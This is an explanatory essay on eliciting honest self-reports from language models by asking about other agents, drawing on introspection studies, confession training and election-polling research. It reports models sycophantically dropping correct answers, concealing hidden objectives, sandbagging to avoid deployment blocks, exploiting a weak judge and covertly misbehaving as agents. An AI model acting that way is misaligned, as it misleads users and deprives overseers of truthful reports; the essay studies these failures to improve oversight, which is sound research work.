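# Eliciting honest reports from AI systems by asking about others rather than themselves

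## What it means to ask an AI about others

Indirect elicitation is any method of learning about a respondent, or about the truth of some matter, without relying on the respondent's plain answer about itself. Survey researchers use it when people distort their answers, as they do about drug use or prejudice, and economists have designed payment schemes for eliciting opinions that nobody can check. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer questions about their own conduct, and AI researchers have begun to try these methods on them. The direct alternative is a self-report, which is a model's answer to a question about its own behaviour, beliefs or aims.

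A developer may want to know how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects. For example, a user asks for 17 × 6, the model answers 102, the user says it is surely 96, and the model apologises and agrees. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy, and the developer can measure it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) drew a thousand mathematical and medical questions and objected to the models' answers in four escalating steps, the last of which cited a source. The finished versions of three small open models switched from a right answer to a wrong one at rates between 42.6% and 67.9%. Such a rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped, then measures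 the share of those on which the model switches to a wrong answer when a wrong opinion is stated. That share rose when the disagreement continued over several rounds.

Measurement is also expensive, especially for long tasks in which a model uses tools or deals with several parties, and tests cover only a small part of what a model will meet in use. The developer may therefore prefer to ask the model, either directly ("Would you give way?") or indirectly ("Would a typical AI assistant?" or "What will the other models answer?"). In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give way and how often a capable AI assistant would. It answered 0% to both. Its measured rate differed between exam subjects, so 0% cannot have been right for all of them, but it is harder to say what went wrong.

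### What a model learns in training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which a developer gives a language model the beginnings of documents, such as news articles, code and forum threads, and trains it to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning trains the resulting "base model" further on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests with good replies, and the model learns to produce similar replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and a reward makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from rewards based on a check, such as a program that tests whether code runs. Peer prediction, one of the methods examined below, would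 be another source of reward, for questions where human judges are unreliable and no check exists.

None of these stages gives the model a record of its own behavior. Yang and colleagues could measure sycophancy after each stage because the developers of the three models they studied had released a copy from each one. In OLMo 3, the rate of dropped correct answers was 78.4% after pre-training, 60.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 63.8% after training on human preferences and 67.9% in the finished model. Nobody chose these rates, and ordinary training does not show them to the model. Blandfort and Pawar make the similar point that pre-training supplies plenty of text about AI assistants, but no stage rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

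Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the base model can imitate, and say that users mostly interact with that character. A question addressed to "you" would then draw on a description of the Assistant, much of it assembled from what people have written about AI systems in general. They are unsure how complete this account is, but if it is roughly right, there is no strong reason to expect an answer about "you" to contain more private information than an answer about assistants in general.

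### Not knowing and not telling

A direct answer can be false because the model lacks the information, or because it has the information and answers otherwise. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate these cases in *The MASK Benchmark*. They call a model inaccurate when its belief is false, and say it lies when it states something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept it. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives under no pressure, provided that the answer stays the same across repeated and related questions. They then put the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful and compared the two answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest under pressure.

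The test assumes that a model's unpressured answer is honest, so a model that concealed something from every questioner, whether or not they applied pressure, would show no difference between S and B and would pass as honest.

A model's ignorance is also hard to detect from its answers, because models seldom answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when uncertain because training and test scores reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A precise answer such as 0% is therefore not evidence that the model had any basis for it.

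Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and watches for a stronger response. Dingeto instructed eight models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then used their internal activity to identify which option each one "recognised". This method identified the concealed right answer with an accuracy of 70% to 87%. On questions that the models did not know, accuracy was 28% to 40%, where chance gives 25%, and it fell to that level when further training had removed the knowledge. So, at least for exam facts, hiding an answer differs from not knowing it, and the difference can sometimes be detected. But the examiner needs access to the model's internals, and a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the method.

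It is less clear whether the difference carries over to behaviour. A model answering an exam question can recognise the one right option, but it may have nothing comparable to recognise when asked how often it gives way across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this rate exists only in how the model acts, and that no single computation represents it. If so, the model has no information about its own rate that it could hide or that clever wording could elicit. They concede that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

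The two faults call for different remedies. People often give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias, and a model trained on human approval may do the same. An indirect question can help with this because a model can estimate how often AI agents in general give way without admitting anything about itself. Rewording the question doesn't help with ignorance, because it adds no information. Help must then come from others who know more, or from the fact that models behave alike. If most assistants give way more readily on law than on algebra, a model that has learned this can rank the two subjects correctly for itself, but it could do the same for any other assistant.

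### Facts about the model and facts about the world

How often a model gives way is a fact about the model, but counting the correct answers it drops also requires knowing which answers were correct. Yang and colleagues can distinguish these harmful switches from those where the user's objection moves the model from a wrong answer to a right one, because they can grade each answer. Grading is easy for 17 × 6, but a disputed diagnosis or a forecast may have no answer key. The developer then has to establish the correct answer before the model's rate of harmful switches is even defined.

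A method for learning how a model behaves can be useless for finding the correct answer to a factual question, and vice versa. Asking a model about AI agents in general may show how that model tends to behave, but it cannot establish whether a diagnosis is correct. Comparing many models' diagnoses may establish this without showing what any one of the models would do under pressure.

| Method | In the opening case | Target | Fault it might repair |
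|---|---|---|---|
| Generic-agent question | "How often would capable AI agents in general give way?" | The model | Not telling |
| Deniable question | The model states only how many items on a list apply to it, with "I give way" among them | The model | Not telling |
| Expectation question | "What will the other models answer?" | Either | Not telling; also not knowing, if some respondents know more than the rest |
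| Peer prediction | Each model's answer earns a score that depends on the other models' answers | Chiefly the world | Not telling; also not knowing, if the scores pick out the better-informed |

Peer prediction can in principle also be applied to a fact about a model, but only if other respondents have some information about that model. If only one system knows the fact, there are no other informed reports to compare with its own.

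### Changing the question and changing the reward

The methods in the top three rows of the table change the question but not the respondent's incentives. They rely on the assumption that the respondent's view of others carries information about the respondent or about the world.

For people, the best-known basis for this assumption is the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's choices. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four language models for it. They described an everyday dilemma, told the model which of two options it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. In a story about term papers, Claude 3 put support for individual papers at 60% when told that it had chosen them, and at 40% when told that it had chosen group work. GPT-4's estimate barely changed in that story, though each of the four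 models showed the effect in three of the four stories. This supports the assumption only weakly, because an estimate that follows a choice stated in the prompt doesn't show that estimates would reveal a disposition the prompt left out. The researchers report in a footnote that the effect also appeared when the models chose freely, which is closer to what a developer would need.

The assumption has a more intuitive basis when the target is the world. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models, and slides on the same work by Qiu and colleagues begin with the puzzle of how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. Somebody who has worked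 out 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but somebody who says 3 is unlikely to predict 4. A judge who knows no geometry could therefore favour the person who predicts the other's answer but whose own answer the other doesn't predict. This inference requires both people to answer honestly and to have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in the private information, or signals, they then receive.

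Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that need no answer key. They reward an answer according to its relation to other respondents' answers. In Qiu and colleagues' version, an answer scores higher the more it helps to predict the others. Such a rule affects a language model's incentives only if the developer uses the scores as the reward in training, or if the model works out how to score well while answering and tries to do so. In other cases, the developer can still use the scores to rank answers.

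This family of methods assumes that the other respondents' answers provide an honest and independent standard for comparison. Honesty matters because the usual guarantee is that truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent gains by being the only one to lie. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool of respondents can make up for some disagreement in priors. Judging whether the answers are independent requires some understanding of correlation.

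### What a correlation means

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Suppose a model predicts how often it will give way in each of fifty exam subjects, and the developer then measures the actual rates. At a correlation of 1, the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the measured rates. At 0, the measured rates show no overall tendency to rise or fall with the predictions. A correlation of 0.3 is weak. The predictions account for about 9% of the variation in the measured rates (0.3 squared), and for bell-shaped data they put two randomly chosen subjects in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

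Correlation ignores the overall level. A model that understated every rate by 20 percentage points would still score a perfect 1, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the average signed error. In principle, uniform flattery lowers the estimates without changing the correlation, while ignorance destroys the correlation. Flat denial blurs this distinction, because answering 0% for every subject gives no ordering, whatever the reason, and they score the correlation as zero.

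Between respondents a high correlation can be bad news. If two models' errors correlate at 0 they err independently, and at 1 they err on exactly the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out the consequence for two models that check the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of them, and r is the correlation of their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

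p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and err independently, they share a mistake on 0.5% of false claims. The figure rises to 5% if the worse model also makes every mistake the better one makes. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%, five times the independent rate, and on those claims their agreement looks exactly like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues, reading verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models, found average error correlations of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. Errors in forecasts can be much more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. A rule that rewarded each of those three models for matching the other two would often have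 rewarded a shared mistake.

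## How far direct self-report can be trusted

Indirect questions are worth asking only if they produce more accurate answers than direct ones. The accuracy of direct self-reports depends heavily on the question. After a little extra training, a language model can almost always report that its instructions contain a secret objective, but its descriptions of how it tends to behave are usually much less informative and often flattering.

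### Predicting itself better than an outsider can

A model could answer questions about itself correctly from facts that any outsider could learn. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test to rule this out. They defined introspection as knowledge that originates in a model's internal states and could not be derived from its training data. Their test trains two models, M1 (e.g. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) and M2 (e.g. OpenAI's GPT-4o), on the same examples of M1's behaviour. If M1 then predicts its own behaviour on new tasks better than M2 predicts it, M1 is presumably using something that the examples did not contain.

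One hypothetical question asked what the second character of the model's response would be if a user asked it to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate session, the researchers gave the model the list itself. If it wrote "Togo", the right prediction was "o". Asking for a property of the answer rather than the answer itself stopped the model from just continuing the list. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the models on 30,000 examples from one group of datasets and tested them on another.

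Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Afterwards, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, though generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. Giving the outside model extra examples made little difference. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without any hypothetical questions. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

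These results are respectable, but they don't extend far. The models could not beat the simple guess when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model silently works out its answer and then reads off the property, which is feasible for one word but not for a story. A bigger problem for developers is that the models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared for sycophancy. Llama learned to predict whether it would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" and was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same record, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

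Later work has disputed even the positive result. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that M1 and M2 differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so M2 may do worse for reasons unrelated to introspection. They compared models with nearly identical knowledge, without extra training. A model's stated judgements about language predicted the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they predicted those assigned by a closely related model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interprets the two findings together as suggesting that models predict themselves better than they predict others because their predictions and behaviour rely on the same learned abstractions, which doesn't require a mechanism for inspecting their own processing.

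In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain (privileged access), and the system must represent those states as its own. Silent simulation of the kind Binder and colleagues propose would meet only the first condition. That is arguably enough for a developer who wants a forecast, since a correct simulation is useful whether or not it counts as introspection, as long as the system can predict its own behavior better than outsiders can.

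In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare meeting a weaker definition to a patient reading a thermometer and correctly reporting a fever, which anyone else in the room could do. They tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the true setting. In a further comparison, they were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

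Two studies from 2026 test questions closer to those a developer would ask, and their results conflict. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". Training on such cases also helped models in quite different settings, such as predicting whether a user's stated opinion had swayed an answer. But when the researchers ran the M1/M2 comparison on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did.

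Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find an advantage, and they found it in all five of the model families they compared, which included much larger models. Each model made a judgement, such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model then predicted the first one's judgement about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. They scored explanations by

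(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes on balance. Across 18 models it ranged from 11% to 37%. To look for an advantage over outsiders, the researchers took the top three models from each family and substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The score fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. So most of the benefit came from having a plausible explanation at all, and only a small part from having the model's own. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

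Those few points concern a particular judgement that the model was making at the time, with all the relevant facts in the prompt, so they are not evidence of general self-knowledge.

### Flattering answers

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a 100-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. As the number of questions shown at once rose from one to twenty, GPT-4's scores on the four admired traits went up and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large. Llama 3's scores shifted by 0.98 standard deviations as the number rose from one to ten.

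The answers probably shift because a longer list of questions makes the purpose clearer. When shown five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality test more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five questions. Reversing the wording of the items roughly halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing with statements may explain some of it. The experiment only compares sets of answers with each other, so it doesn't establish which set was closer to the models' behaviour.

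Newer measurements have a similar gap. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model took the test twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. Scores on ordinary rating scales shifted strongly, which shows how easily a model can fake such a test on request, but not how much it flatters itself unprompted. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed 45 questionnaires and found that a single component, which partly tracked how socially desirable the responses were, accounted for 47.1% of the variance in models' scores. Questionnaires meant to measure empathy, personality and emotional control may therefore be measuring one common style of answering.

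The questionnaires might be at fault for the gap between self-report and behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) asks whether the gap comes from language models or from a framework already known to predict behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) addresses this by replacing the human traits with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as excessive refusal, hedging and sycophantic agreement. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Human raters and AI judges also assessed samples of the models' behaviour, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.51 on average. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at 0.09.

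*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' agreement with statements about themselves with their behaviour in scenarios built from those same statements. Even with this close match, the self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked. Across nine behavioural evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.04 between self-reports and measured rates. Reported harmful behaviour was also 0.15 lower when models were asked about "you" than when they were asked about AI agents in general.

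A developer who validated the questionnaire only against AI judges could miss this failure and conclude that it worked fairly well. For one trait in the 25-model study, responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples.

### Training models to admit what they did

Direct questions work much better when the model has something definite to admit. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges built from 385 school-level questions. In each exchange, the assistant gave a right or wrong answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. None of the exchanges involved secrets.

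The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in its instructions and an order to keep it confidential. For example, a travel-booking agent was told to use only American Airlines, even though it was much more expensive. When later asked whether it had a hidden objective, the trained model averaged an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and a perfect score is 1. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases with no hidden objective.

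The researchers also tried to recover the content of each objective, which they divided into three details. A detail counted as disclosed if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model disclosed none. A rival method, which inserted a false earlier admission into the conversation, also recovered none. This comparison favors the new method because the researchers could not run a stronger version of the rival method on GPT-4.1. In that version, the questioner writes the opening words of the model's reply, and it worked significantly better on Claude Sonnet 4.

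The results still depended on how the questions were worded. Opening with a multiple-choice question worked best, an open question about the secret objective led to more denials, and questions about "harm" were less effective. The trained model also pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before. It reported what its instructions contained, whether or not it had carried them out.

OpenAI has trained a model to make admissions about its conduct as well as its instructions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward scores the confession for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer,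 so the model isn't penalised for admitting a fault. In one example, a user asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but didn't get the counts right, then reported the failure in its confession.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That average includes cases where it behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it had misbehaved in half of the cases, that share would be about 9%. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed an error.

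Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that being honest in a confession is usually an easier way for a model to earn the reward than fooling the judge. Suppose a genuine solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance. The model then does better by cheating in its main answer. In the confession, falsely denying the cheat might also succeed half the time, but admitting it and pointing to where it happened should succeed more often, because the judge can easily verify it. An experiment with a judge that was bad at counting words supports this. The main answers increasingly exploited the judge's weakness, while confessions trained with the same judge became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed nearly every violation.

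The argument is weaker where the judge cannot tell a false "I followed every instruction" from a true one, because a false denial may then receive as much reward as an admission. It is also harder to get models to report their motives than their actions. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), Barak and colleagues found that results appeared to worsen after confession training. Most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid a score that would block its deployment.

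In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) later trained agents to call a reporting tool during the task when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%. The training used misbehaviour the agents had been told to commit, but they also learned to report misbehaviour nobody had requested.

### Reporting a fact and forecasting a disposition

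Most of the successes involve a fact available to the model when it answers, either an objective in its instructions or an error in a conversation it can still read. After apologising for correctly saying that 17 × 6 is 102, for example, a model can reread the exchange, redo the calculation and admit that it shouldn't have changed its answer. It may have no such record to consult when asked about a disposition, such as how often it will give way to users in future. Training a model to be candid helps it admit the error, but doesn't obviously help it predict its own behaviour.

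*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) provides an unusually direct check on models' self-descriptions. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and the researchers gave each description to other models as instructions. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely those models' choices on 110 either-or questions matched the choices of the model that wrote the description. Without any description, unrelated models already scored about 0.89, and a fresh copy of the same model scored 0.979. The self-descriptions did not improve the match on average at any length from 100 to 2,000 words. When a model was given its own description, the match with its usual choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918.

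The result changed when the researchers first gave the author model an explicit policy of about 150 words that set its preferences. The self-description it wrote under that policy moved other models towards those preferences by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy text itself (0.198). The comparison is imperfect because the author model had the policy in front of it and the two conditions left different amounts of room for improvement. Still, the other models could clearly follow a good self-description.

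For forecasts, an indirect method only has to improve on poor direct self-reports, but for held facts it has to improve on a direct question that already works well after training. Hidden objectives and confessions fall between these cases and are harder to judge. Li and colleagues placed every hidden objective in the prompt, so their detection figures don't establish that a model would admit to an objective it had acquired in training. Confessions are hard to interpret because a model that reports on its own transcript may be using its internal state or just reading the text. Barak and colleagues propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's transcripts, which would apply the logic of the M1/M2 test to confessions, but they had not yet run the comparison.

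## What people reveal when asked about other people

Language models' self-reports are least reliable when a model has to predict its own behaviour. People are often bad at this too, and survey researchers have tried asking them about other people instead. Much of the evidence comes from elections, where pollsters have asked the same voters about themselves and about other people, and the official count shows which answers were more accurate.

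### "Who will win?"

Ordinary polls ask people whom they will vote for (an intention question), while an expectation question asks who they think will win. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared the two using the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that typically asks both questions a month before a presidential election. Their main test covered 345 state-level races in ten elections between 1952 and 2008, with 13,208 respondents. The majority answer to the expectation question was right in 279 races (80.9%), and the majority answer to the intention question was right in 239 (69.3%). In the 76 races where the two majority answers differed, the expectation answer was right 76.3% of the time.

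These samples were tiny, averaging 38 people per state, so voters' own intentions were a very noisy guide and any extra information helped a lot. Rothschild and Wolfers also collected polls from several countries, most with around a thousand respondents. In the last 90 days before an election, the expectation question was right in 83.4% of 338 polls and the intention question in 75.7%. Among the American polls in that group, the rates were closer, at 84.9% and 81.3%. More than 180 days before the election, the expectation question did worse, at 47.8% compared with 62.9% for the intention question. The researchers aren't sure why, but people may not yet know how their friends will vote that early.

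That would fit their general explanation. A voter knows her own intention and something about the intentions of her friends, family and colleagues. The ordinary question collects only her own intention, while the expectation question collects a summary of both.

### What acquaintances add

Suppose that a candidate's true support is 52% and a pollster asks 100 randomly chosen voters about their own votes. The standard error, which measures how far such a poll typically strays by chance, is

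√(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The candidate is only 2 points above the halfway mark, so the poll will put the right person ahead about 66% of the time. Now suppose that each respondent also reports accurately on nine acquaintances, all of them independent random voters. The poll then covers 1,000 people, its standard error falls to 1.6 points, and it puts the right person ahead about 90% of the time.

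Real acquaintances tend to vote alike. If r is the correlation between the votes of any two people in a circle of m, the circle is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent voters. For circles of ten (the respondent and nine acquaintances), the gain shrinks quickly:

| Correlation within a circle | Independent voters per respondent | Standard error with 100 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.6 points |
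| 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 points |

Larger circles don't solve this problem, because a circle can never be worth more than 1/r independent voters.

Overlap between respondents' circles can do more damage. If the 900 reports in the example cover only 300 people, each described by three respondents, the standard error is 2.6 points, even if all those people vote independently. If all 100 respondents describe the same nine people, those nine people's votes make up 90% of the total and the standard error rises to 15 points, three times what it would be if respondents were asked only about themselves. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) treats this kind of repeated counting as "data incest" and warns that the bias of an expectation poll depends strongly on the structure of the social network.

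Rothschild and Wolfers estimated that a typical respondent's expectation was about as accurate as a random sample of eleven voters, including the respondent. They convert this into a circle of about twenty people with similar views. The figure of twenty is less secure, because they also found that slightly less than half of the variation in votes was common to a social circle. By the formula above, any number of people that alike could never provide much more information than two independent voters. The figures may be compatible if respondents know which way their friends lean and allow for it. Rothschild and Wolfers find that a known lean reduces accuracy very little.

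They also checked whether respondents were just repeating the news. If everybody relied on the same newspaper, everybody in a state would expect the same winner, even in a close race. But respondents disagreed a great deal in close races, and shared information accounted for very little of the variation in their expectations in the model.

A language model's nearest equivalent to a circle of friends is probably the text it learned from, which may include transcripts of other assistants, published test results and users' complaints about chatbots. Models from different developers are likely to have learned from much of the same text, so a hundred of them could be like the hundred respondents who all describe the same nine people. Asking one model a hundred times adds no new sources. Models that had worked alongside different systems, and still had access to the records, would be more like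 voters with separate social circles. Disagreement is a rough check here too. If models nearly always agree, even where the truth is finely balanced, they are probably drawing on the same information.

### Social circles and neighbours

People asked who will win a national election may repeat predictions they have heard. For *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) therefore asked Americans in 2016 about the adults they had been in touch with over the past month. Respondents estimated what percentage of these contacts would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate.

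In a poll by the University of Southern California (USC), these social-circle answers predicted the winner in 77% of states, compared with 61% for respondents' own voting intentions. They were also the only answers in the study that pointed to an Electoral College majority for Donald Trump. Asked who would win, respondents in the same poll gave Hillary Clinton a 53.4% chance and Trump 42.5%, possibly because the media expected her to win. In a second poll, by the research company GfK, the social-circle question was only slightly more accurate than the direct one, predicting the winner in 67% of states compared with 65%.

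The results for national vote shares were more mixed. GfK's average error per candidate was 3.3 points with the direct question and 1.6 with the social-circle question, but the biggest improvement was for minor candidates, whose support had been greatly overstated in answers to the direct question. Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 points over Trump. Her estimated lead was 3.0 points with the direct question and 6.5 with the social-circle question.

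The standard error for Clinton's share in the GfK poll was 1.22 points with the direct question and 0.78 with the social-circle question. The direct question would need a sample about 2.4 times as large to match that precision. This gain is well below the tenfold gain in the idealised example, and is roughly what the formula gives for a large circle in which votes correlate at 0.4.

Social-circle questions have since had a good record. The Complexity Science Hub's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025) lists eight elections in the United States and four other countries in which Galesic's team found these questions more accurate than direct questions to the same people.

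In the 2020 election, as Key recounts in *Can these questions continue to make political polls more accurate?*, USC's direct question gave Joe Biden a 10-point lead. The actual margin was 4.5 points, and the social-circle forecast was within a point of that. The team then combined the social-circle answers with respondents' guesses about who would win their state, and wrongly forecast that Trump would narrowly win the Electoral College.

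Asking people about their social circles helps less in a more divided society. Palermo, Brugnoli and colleagues (2025), in *Network topology effects on the social circle polls*, simulated networks of 100,000 voters and varied the share of social ties that joined supporters of opposing candidates. As that share fell, the advantage of social-circle questions over direct questions shrank, and with no such ties it disappeared, because every contact voted as the respondent did. From two American polls of 2016, the researchers estimated that about 24% of a person's contacts supported the other side. In the simulations, social-circle questions did better than direct ones at that level, but when the researchers reduced the real polls to a two-candidate race, each type of question came closer to the result in one poll. The simulations assume that people report their contacts' votes accurately.

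Questions about neighbours became famous in 2024. *How the Trump whale correctly called the election* (Osipovich, 2024) describes a trader known as Théo who bet heavily on Trump and argued that pollsters should ask people how their neighbours would vote. The polling company YouGov had asked such questions for an anonymous client who was betting on the election, surveying 1,000 likely voters in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 600 in North Carolina. When YouGov later compared the answers with the results, it found that the neighbour question had predicted the winner in all four states, while the direct question had done so in two.

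The neighbour question was less accurate than the direct question on the margins. It overstated Trump's support so much that the true result fell outside its 95% interval in every state, while the direct question's interval contained the true result every time. Trump won all four states narrowly, so an error in his favour was enough to name the winner, and YouGov concluded that the method had been right by chance.

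A similar question had erred in the same direction in a poll on the 2022 congressional elections, described in *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (Gelman, 2024). Voters were split roughly evenly in their own intentions, but when they described how their friends, family and colleagues would vote, Republicans led by 12 points among registered voters and by 16 among those certain to vote. Gelman suggests that Republicans may have talked more openly about politics, or had larger social circles and so turned up in more people's answers.

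Gelman also distinguishes two reasons for asking about others. In American election polls, the main worry is that one side's supporters don't respond, but their friends can describe them. In surveys about drinking or sex, the worry is that people respond but give false answers. Success with the first problem is weak evidence that asking about others will solve the second. A developer questioning a model mostly faces the second problem, since the model will usually answer.

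### Predicting generosity

People usually think they are kinder than their peers. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) tested whether this is because people are too cynical about others or too charitable to themselves. They asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive and how many of their peers would. Dunning (2013) reports in *The paradox of knowing* that 83% of the students expected to buy one and that they expected 56% of their peers to, but 43% did.

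The researchers also used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with a partner or betray them. 84% of participants said they would cooperate, and they expected 64% of others to do so. 61% of players actually did. Across the two experiments, predictions about others were off by 13 and 3 percentage points, while predictions about the self were off by 40 and 23.

A later experiment shows that people consider the effect of being in a group when they predict others' behavior, but not when they predict their own. Dunning and a colleague described a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces and asked students whether they would help, either alone or in a group of three. Students put their own chance of helping at about 90% in both cases, but expected the group to reduce other people's helping from 72% to 50%. When the researchers staged the accident, the rate fell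 from 50% to 23%. The students were much too optimistic about others in both situations, but they predicted the size of the drop quite well.

These are group averages, so a person might still know better than anyone else whether she will act. Dunning reports little sign of this. In a voting study, strangers given five pieces of information about a person were about as accurate as that person in predicting whether she would vote, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.51. Binder and colleagues similarly found that, among language models, GPT-4o predicted Llama's sycophancy as well as Llama did.

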